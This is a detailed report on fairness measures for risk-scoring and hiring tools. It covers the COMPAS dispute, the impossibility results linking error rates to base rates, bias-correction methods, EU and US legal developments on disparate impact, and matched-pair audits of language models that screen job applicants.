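The best-known disagreement over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk".

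| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among people who were rearrested, it had rated nearly half of the White defendants as low risk, but only 28% of the Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

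In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company pointed to predictive value, which was similar for both groups even in ProPublica's own table. About six in ten defendants with a higher-risk rating were rearrested, whatever their race. Other critics found that COMPAS was also calibrated. It ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, putting pairs of defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time among White defendants and 62.3% among Black defendants.

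Chouldechova found that the error rates remained very unequal with a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off for "higher risk" that some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only the scores that COMPAS labels "high", 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly given one of these scores.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious problem with the data, a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall share of people who were rearrested from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, but the predictive values do. With ProPublica's overall error rates, the lower share implies that about 52% of higher-risk ratings preceded a rearrest, down from 61%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds,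 but the tool's higher-risk ratings look less reliable than either side had reported.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute were describing the same table, and Chouldechova showed that their measures are tied together by the base rate. The derivation needs only the definitions above. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are Np true cases, and the system catches all but the false negatives:

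TP = Np(1 − FNR)

Of the people it selects, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing FP by the number of people without the outcome, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term of the formula differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The screening tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both countries. For country A, with a base rate of 0.5, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. For country B, with a base rate of 0.3, it gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%.

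The employer can equalise the false positive rates, but another measure will then differ between the groups. For example, it could withdraw 400 of A's 700 invitations at random. A's false positive rate would fall to 20% and its predictive value would stay at 60%, but the employer would turn away 70% of the suitable applicants from A. Or it could find a better test that lowered A's false positive rate to 20% while still missing only 30% of A's suitable applicants. Equalized odds would then hold, but 78% of the people invited from A would succeed, compared with 60% from B.

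The formula also explains much of the COMPAS result. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for White defendants would have been 27%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap of 17 percentage points in false positive rates, compared with the actual gap of 21.

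Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A scoring method can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

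A short argument shows why. Let y be the average score of a group's suitable members and x the average score of its unsuitable members. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who succeed, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both countries. In country A, where p is 0.5, the equation becomes 1 − y = x. In country B, where p is 0.3, it becomes 0.3(1 − y) = 0.7x. Both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, so every unsuitable applicant must score 0% and every suitable one 100%.

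Neither exception helps the employer much. Nobody can predict job performance perfectly. With equal base rates, giving everyone the same score always meets all three conditions, but that doesn't help the employer choose between applicants. Tolerating small differences doesn't avoid the conflict either, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies equally to a panel of human recruiters who write down their estimates.

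### Whether the conflict matters

The measures conflict less when the system is more accurate. If the screening tool's predictive value rose from 60% to 90% in both countries, with the same false negative rate, its false positive rates would fall from 47% and 20% to about 8% and 3%, and the gap between them would shrink from 27 points to less than five. An employer faced with unequal error rates should therefore ask whether it could collect better information before deciding which group to favour.

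Corbett-Davies and Goel make the more basic objection that the theorems mainly show several flawed criteria to be incompatible with one another, which they consider no great loss. They would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody, based on costs and benefits. If detaining a defendant costs c, preventing a crime is worth b, and the defendant has a probability r of committing one, detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, or when r is at least c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50%.

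Such a rule usually produces unequal error rates, even when every estimate is correct. Suppose country A has 500 applicants with a 70% chance of success and 500 with a 20% chance, while country B has 200 and 800. The employer knows these chances and invites everyone above 50%. Two people with the same chance always get the same answer, and 70% of the people invited from each country succeed. Yet the employer rejects 22% of the suitable applicants from A and 53% of those from B, because a larger share of B's suitable applicants had only a 20% chance. Error rates depend on how these chances are spread across the whole group, as well as on how the employer treats people near the threshold, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality.

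The argument is strong, but it depends on 20% being the best estimate anyone could make. B's 800 low-scoring applicants include 160 who would succeed. If a skills test could separate the 800 into 200 people with a 65% chance of success and 600 with a 5% chance, the employer would invite the 200 and reject 10% of B's suitable applicants instead of 53%. A high false negative rate shows where the tool's information is worst, though it can't prove that the employer treated B unfairly.

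Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives an example in which police arrest more innocent people, the risk tool correctly rates them as low risk, and the false positive rate falls. With ProPublica's figures, about 1,640 such arrests of Black people would have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate, even though COMPAS would still have wrongly rated the same 805 people as higher risk.

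Calibration is just as easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this abuse to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank that wanted to avoid minority borrowers could ignore income and credit history and score everyone by their neighbourhood's average risk of default. If minority and majority borrowers within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

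A tool can also be calibrated for one kind of group and badly miscalibrated for another. In Broward County, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a fair score sometimes has to take sex into account, as Wisconsin's does, because ignoring it overstates women's risk of reoffending.

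Their single threshold has limits too, some of which they acknowledge. It assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it, but detaining a Black defendant might do more social damage than detaining a White one, which could justify different thresholds. It also treats each decision separately. A university may want a diverse class because all its students benefit, and a threshold on individual merit leaves out that benefit.

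Chouldechova's reason for caring about error rates is what the decision does to people. Suppose a court gives the minimum sentence to low-risk defendants and the maximum to high-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the sentences of Black and White defendants is then

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants)

If a high score added 12 months to a sentence, then at the false positive rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months longer than White defendants who would not. They have done nothing to deserve the extra time, and the tool's equal predictive value for both groups does not make up for it. If a high score brought extra help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour them.

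Whether one measure should take priority therefore depends partly on the decision's consequences. For the screening tool, calibration is a sensible first check. If a score of 70% reflects a lower chance of being suitable in one country than in another, recruiters are relying on an inaccurate score, whatever else they value. Calibration is only a minimum, so the employer should then compare how often the tool rejects suitable applicants from each country, since those are the people it harms.

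### Errors in the counts

All of this assumes the confusion table is correct, but in practice an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. It can calculate selection rates and predictive values, and so check for the kind of equality Northpointe defended, but it can't calculate the false positive and false negative rates needed to check for the kind ProPublica wanted.

Recorded outcomes may also be wrong, as when managers' ratings reflect prejudice. Suppose the employer hires all of B's 1,200 applicants as an experiment, and managers record 60 of the 360 who succeed as failures. If the tool would have rejected 30% of these 60, the same share as of all 360, the measured false negative rate stays at 30%, but the measured predictive value falls from 60% to 50% and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 23%. If the tool has learned the managers' prejudice, it may be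 that it would have rejected all 60. The measured false negative rate then falls to 16%, and the tool looks better because it repeats the managers' mistakes.

The COMPAS figures have this weakness because they record arrests rather than crimes. The equal predictive value that Northpointe defended therefore means equal accuracy in predicting arrests, which may hide unequal accuracy in predicting behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers often switch to violent offences, where they expect arrests to be a better guide to behaviour. But violent offences are rarer and harder to predict, and only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of them were correct.

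Even correct records may be too few. If a tool rejects 30% of the 20 suitable applicants in a small group, the usual 95% interval for its true false negative rate is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/20)

or roughly 10% to 50%. The four-fifths ratio can turn on a single person. If ten people from a third country apply, five interviews give a selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.86 to country A, which passes. Four interviews give a ratio of 0.69, which fails.

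ProPublica had the same difficulty with small groups. After allowing for criminal history, age, sex and later arrests, it estimated how each ethnic group's odds of a higher-risk score compared with those of White defendants. The odds for Black defendants were estimated at between 1.4 and 1.8 times as high, while the range for Native American defendants ran from slightly lower to 18 times as high. An auditor who treats the absence of a statistically significant gap as proof of fairness will therefore tend to conclude that a system is fair to the smallest groups, whether or not it is.

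The number of groups to check also grows quickly. ProPublica's comparison of error rates focused on Black and White defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, on the grounds that tools developed mainly on White people may work less well for more varied minorities. An employer that combined two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status would have 96 groups. With 2,400 applicants, each group would contain 25 people on average. Even if the tool were perfectly fair, testing each group at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms on average.

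Combining groups makes the estimates steadier but can hide the people whom a system treats worst. For this reason, the auditing firm Eticas grades a system by its worst result instead of its average. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains this rule using a test of data leaks. Applied to 96 small groups, the rule would often pick out a group that had scored badly by chance. An auditor can guard against this by naming the groups of most concern in advance and retesting any alarming result on new applicants.

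### Groups that nobody recorded

Many organisations can't make any of these comparisons because they don't know who belongs to which group. ProPublica could use the race the sheriff's office had recorded for each defendant, but an employer may never have asked applicants about their ethnicity or religion. Some auditors guess a person's group from a name or address. Wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool rejects 30% of the suitable applicants in one group and 50% in another group of the same size. If the auditor assigns one person in five to the wrong group, the measured rates will be 34% and 46%, and the 20-point gap will look like a 12-point gap.

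Privacy law is one reason for the missing data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the EU's main AI law, shows that the Act adopts the same categories. Sex and age are not among them. An employer that already records its employees' sex can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

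The AI Act originally gave one only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, replaced that exemption with a wider one, Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may now "exceptionally" process special categories of data, to the extent that this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

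- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects privacy with up-to-date measures, including pseudonyms.
- It keeps the data secure, documents access to them and admits only authorised people.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
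- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the same permission, under the same conditions, to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. It also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For all of them, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives the example of scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services. This wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

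In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the proposal, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard. The safeguards make auditing harder. A provider will struggle to hire an outside auditor if it may not let any other party see the data, and if it deletes the data after fixing a bias, it will have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

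The screening tool is high-risk because the Act puts recruitment software in that class. Its provider can already use the exemption, but the duty to examine the tool's data for bias applies only from 2 December 2027. The same regulation postponed that duty from August 2026. The employer, as a deployer, may use the exemption but does not have to.

The Act also leaves the choice of measure largely open. Galdon Clavell and colleagues observe that its duties assume evaluators can break "fairness" down into measurable criteria, yet it gives them little guidance on how. A provider might therefore collect applicants' ethnicity lawfully and report that its tool's predictive value is the same for every group, without mentioning that the false positive rate is 47% for one group and 20% for another.

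## Filtering statistical bias before, during and after training

A developer can correct statistical bias before, during or after training, but an employer that buys a finished tool can usually adjust only the tool's scores. To treat groups differently at that stage, the employer has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

### Better labels, more data and reweighing

A faulty label is the first thing to fix, because most other methods rely on the labels being correct. In the American health programme, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked highest. The employer could similarly replace managers' overall ratings with a narrower record, such as how many customer complaints each employee resolved, after checking that managers assign the easy complaints evenly.

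If the labels are sound but a group is small, collecting more data from that group helps most. A rejection rate of 30% measured on 20 suitable applicants has a margin of error of 20 points, and a hundred more records would cut it to 8. In a group that already has 1,000 records, another hundred would reduce the margin only from 2.8 points to 2.7. The employer also needs data on people it would normally reject, which it can get, for instance, by advancing a small random share of them to the next stage.

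Reweighing, a method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, changes how much each existing record counts. Every record gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose the training data contain 600 people from group A, of whom 300 succeeded in the job, and 400 from group B, of whom 100 succeeded. Group A makes up 60% of the data. Of all the people, 40% succeeded and 30% were successful members of A, so each of the latter gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 0.8.

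| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeded | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| A, failed | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, succeeded | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, failed | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

Both groups now have a weighted success rate of 40%. During training, the algorithm multiplies each person's contribution to the total error by that person's weight, so a mistake about a successful member of B counts twice as much as one about a successful member of A.

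Suppose that in each group, 80% of those who succeeded had passed a skills test, as had 20% of those who did not succeed. In the raw data, 80% of A's passers succeeded, compared with 57% of B's. If the threshold is 60%, a model that can infer the group will therefore invite A's passers and reject B's. In the weighted data, the success rate among passers is 73% for both groups, so the model invites everyone who passed. The selection rates are still unequal, at 50% for A and 35% for B, because a larger share of A passed.

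Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the records are. If they are accurate, a score of 73% is too low for A's passers and too high for B's, and reweighing has miscalibrated the tool. If prejudiced managers recorded some of B's successes as failures, 73% may be closer to the truth than 57%. Reweighing therefore suits a developer who has reason to distrust the labels but can't replace them.

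*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) emphasises that methods of this kind work with any learning algorithm, but notes that researchers have lacked standard tools for comparing them. With text, the developer can also write new examples. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) trained a classifier on short sentences about people in various professions. It was 96.7% accurate, with a 7.2-point gap between the sexes. Adding copies of the sentences with the pronouns swapped cut the gap to 0.7 points but reduced accuracy to 95.6%. When a language model paraphrased the swapped sentences, the gap was 1.9 points and accuracy rose to 99.1%. The sentences were very simple, though, and a résumé can indicate a person's sex in many ways besides pronouns.

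### Penalties and adversaries

During training, the developer can make the learning algorithm minimise more than its prediction error:

error + λ × gap

The gap might be the difference between two groups' selection rates or false negative rates, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose one version of the screening tool misjudges 20% of applicants and has a 15-point gap, while another misjudges 21% and has a 5-point gap. With λ at 0, the algorithm chooses the first version. With λ at 0.2, it chooses the second, because the error rate plus λ times the gap is 0.23 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The two tie when λ is 0.1, where each point cut from the gap offsets one more error per 1,000 applicants.

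With a constraint, the developer instead sets a limit, such as a gap of at most 5 points, and the algorithm finds the most accurate model that respects it, however much accuracy is lost. Either way, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

Many learning algorithms improve a model through tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually moves nobody across the threshold. The gap in selection rates then stays the same, which gives the algorithm no information about which direction would reduce it. Developers therefore penalise a smoother substitute, such as the gap in average scores. But equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. If half of group A scores 90% and half scores 10%, while everyone in group B scores 50%, both averages are 50%, but a threshold of 60% selects half of A and nobody from B.

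Adversarial training uses a second model instead of a fixed formula. This adversary predicts each person's group from the first model's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The developer trains the adversary to predict the group accurately, and trains the first model to predict the label while making the adversary less accurate. If there are two groups of equal size and the adversary is right only half the time, it is doing no better than chance, though a stronger adversary might do better. Karri and Mallireddy describe some of these methods as brittle because the results depend on how powerful the adversary is and when it is trained.

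When base rates differ between groups, removing every trace of group from a model's scores also removes accurate information, because a high score is itself evidence that someone belongs to the group with more successes. In 2018, Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving the adversary the true label as well as the model's predictions. The adversary then has to distinguish the groups among people with the same outcome, so training the model to defeat it pushes the model towards equalized odds instead of equal selection rates.

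### Separate thresholds and coin flips

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to reach equalized odds without retraining the model. The simplest step is to give each group its own threshold. If 70% of group A's suitable applicants score above 0.6 and 70% of group B's score above 0.5, those thresholds give both groups a false negative rate of 30%.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which thresholds alone may not achieve. Lowering a group's threshold admits more suitable and more unsuitable applicants, in proportions that depend on how well the tool works for that group. Suppose the tool gives only a yes or a no and works less well for B. The employer again has 600 applicants from A, half of them suitable, and 400 from B, a quarter of them suitable.

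| | Suitable applicants invited | Unsuitable applicants invited |
|---|---|---|
| A, before correction | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| B, before and after | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| A, after correction | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

If the tool answers only yes or no, the employer's only fixed rules are to follow it, do the opposite, invite everybody or invite nobody. None of these gives A the same two rates as B, but choosing among them at random can. For each applicant from A, the employer follows the tool with a probability of 50%, invites them regardless of its answer with a probability of 10%, and rejects them regardless with a probability of 40%. A suitable applicant from A then has a 0.5 × 80% + 10% = 50% chance of being invited, and an unsuitable one has a 0.5 × 20% + 10% = 20% chance.

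This pair of rates produces the fewest errors of any that both groups could share, but the share of correct decisions still falls from 77% to 68%. Two applicants from group A with identical applications can also get different answers, which a recruiter would struggle to explain to the one who was rejected.

### Equality that helps nobody

In this example, 90 suitable people from A lose an interview and nobody from B gains one. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many fairness methods reach equality by making the better-served group worse off, because they measure only the gap between groups. A medical test that missed more cancers in one group than in another could pass such a check if it began to miss more cancers in the better-served group.

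Hardt and colleagues saw a benefit in this loss, because a decision-maker that misses good applicants when its tool predicts poorly for group B has a reason to collect better information about that group. The argument is persuasive for an employer that is harmed by its own errors and can improve its tool. It is weaker for a hospital whose patients are harmed while they wait for the improvement.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 70% of its suitable members. Group A already exceeds that standard, so its applicants lose nothing. To reach it for group B with the same tool, the employer could also interview a random 40% of the B applicants the tool rejects. That would mean 116 more interviews and, on average, 20 more suitable applicants found. A large employer may be able to afford this, and a short skills test for those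 116 people might be cheaper still.

### What the corrections cost in practice

No method is clearly best in benchmarks. In 2023 Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods across many combinations of dataset, model and measure. The methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in 46%. In a quarter of cases, they made both worse. The best method beat the others in only 30% of cases, so developers can't safely choose one from a ranking without testing it on their own task.

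*Where to Intervene?* (2026) found an advantage for corrections made after training. The benchmark used synthetic data, generated to resemble real records but with noise added to protect people's privacy. The two methods applied after training were the equalized odds correction and reject-option classification, which changes only uncertain decisions near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group. In 11,088 comparisons, the better of the two beat methods applied before training 72.8% of the time and methods applied during training 79.2% of the time. Its average advantage was small, about 0.02 and 0.03 respectively, on a score for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

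That result partly contradicts the usual view, repeated in Karri and Mallireddy's survey of earlier research, that methods used during training preserve accuracy better than changes made afterwards. The privacy noise may explain the difference, because it moves the training data away from the real population. *Where to Intervene?* found that methods used before or during training were more fragile under such shifts. It also found that a method that worked with one synthetic data generator could have little effect with another.

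Populations also change. Suppose the employer sets thresholds that give both countries a false negative rate of 30%. If B's next applicants include more people whose schools taught them to write the kind of résumé the tool scores highly, B's rate might fall to 20% while A's stays at 30%. The correction would then disadvantage applicants in A. Frances Ding and colleagues reported in 2021, using American census data, that training a model in one state and testing it in another had unpredictable effects on accuracy and fairness. A multinational employer should therefore check any correction in each country, and check it again when the applicants change.

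### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Another approach keeps the learning method unchanged and searches for a fairer model among those it can produce. Small changes in the inputs, the settings or even the random starting point lead training to a different model, and many of these models can predict an outcome about equally well. Two models that are each right 80% of the time may be wrong about different people. The developer can train several hundred models, discard those noticeably less accurate than the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The chosen model needn't use anyone's group, and every applicant faces the same threshold.

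A developer who searches many models for the one with the smallest gap can also be misled by chance. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the test sample is small enough that each measured gap has a typical error of 3 points. If those errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 4.4 points on average, although the model that shows it is no fairer than the rest. The developer therefore has to check the chosen model on fresh data. Partly for this reason, Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded in 2025 that the law can't define a less discriminatory algorithm by numbers alone and needs a standard of reasonable effort.

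Searching among models can reduce a disparity with little or no loss of accuracy, but it can't be relied on to remove one. If every accurate model depends on the same faulty label, searching among them will keep the fault. A better label or a new source of information can achieve more, so searching is most useful after the developer has dealt with those.

### The dispute over disparate impact

American law makes the choice of method risky. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, courts have also applied it to neutral practices with unequal effects. In these disparate impact claims, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business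 necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would cause less disparity.

An employer therefore risks a claim of disparate impact if it leaves a disparity alone, and a claim of disparate treatment if it uses people's group to correct it. Separate thresholds are the hardest correction to defend, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a court could well treat a résumé score as such a test. Reweighing uses group membership in training but can produce a model that applies one rule to everybody, and a search uses it only to compare finished models. Both are easier to defend, but an employer that adopts either to change the racial mix of its hires still has a racial purpose.

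The standard example of the dilemma is the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using them.

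In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A Justice Department press release quotes the order as saying that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where outcomes differ between groups. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency for dropping her complaint that strict quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks.

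On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, followed with the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's interpretation, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional because it can make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent. The office argued that this pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, and that the government may not cause employers to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination.

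The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore narrow all three steps of a claim. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Applicants who propose an alternative would have to prove that it would work equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment would prevail. Statistics could still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

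The memo draws on Heriot's (2020) argument, in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, that nearly every real job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If so, an employer trying to avoid every possible claim could hardly select anyone. That is a good reason not to treat a disparity as proof of wrongdoing, but the existing three-step test already lets an employer justify a practice that produces one. The dispute is about how much evidence an employer should need to justify it.

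In its memo, the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. That would cover a developer who picked one of 200 equally accurate models because it selected more Black applicants. Yet the Office also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact as grounds for suspecting discrimination. These positions are hard to reconcile, since the obvious reason to adopt the alternative is to reduce the disparity. An employer faces less legal risk if it can show that it chose a model because it was more accurate or used inputs more relevant to the job.

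Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, answered the memo on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the memo relies heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone, and that it gives no evidence that the law pressures employers to make decisions based on race. They also warn that the memo would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

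*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives an example of what such checks can catch. In 2021 the EEOC used disparate-impact law to win relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows adds that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects people of every race and both sexes. The case supports the argument that validation can help good applicants without giving any group preference, but it doesn't show how often employers respond to legal risk as the Justice Department fears.

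The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate-impact liability in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September, calling it "a longstanding, constitutional tool" for removing unnecessary barriers and exposing well-disguised intentional discrimination. They say that neither the president nor a federal agency can change laws passed by Congress, and that state protections remain in force. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), reject the claim that Title VII demands "racial proportionality", which they say contradicts the text of the statute.

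The memo does not bind courts, and applicants can still sue under Title VII and state law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports warnings from lawyers and labour economists that the memo does not free employers to stop monitoring selection tools for unequal effects. Employers may soon lose the federal guidance they have used for this monitoring. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

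The Supreme Court may clarify how far an institution can go in choosing a neutral rule for its effect on different groups. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that in October the Court took up a case from Montgomery County, Maryland. The school district began considering the poverty level of applicants' schools when admitting pupils to selective programmes, after which the share of Asian American pupils fell. Lower courts dismissed a lawsuit by parents because Asian Americans were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminated against it.

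The case concerns public schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could also affect employment law. If the parents win and courts extend the reasoning to hiring, applicants from A could challenge an employer's choice of a less discriminatory model even if the model still selected 50% of them and only 35% of applicants from B.

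## Testing and correcting language models that judge people

A language model that screens applicants is not trained on labelled hiring records, so there are none to correct or reweight. Its answers also depend on instructions that a recruiter can quickly rewrite, after which earlier test results may no longer apply. The model can generate a fluent justification for every decision, but the justification may omit the deciding factor. Auditors therefore examine how the model's outputs change with its inputs, mainly through matched-pair tests.

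### A matched-pair test, step by step

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* adapts experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers. The audit used 6,006 American adverts for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of profiles for each advert. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each of 14 models received the profiles one at a time and returned a yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

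That produced 24,024 pairs per model. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends on the split pairs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in favour of White names is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

With b and c for the two kinds of split pair and n for all pairs, the standard error of the gap is

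√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 0.155 points here, which gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. This formula treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs shared each advert. The researchers therefore also drew 2,000 random samples of whole adverts and recalculated the gap in each, which gave the same interval. An employer that tested only 500 pairs, with the same share of split pairs, would get an interval from roughly 0 to 4 points and could hardly tell a serious bias from none.

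A small gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave split answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its gap of 3 points in favour of Black names implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 favoured the other. Decisions in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, so it would miss most of the applicants who lost an interview because of a change of name.

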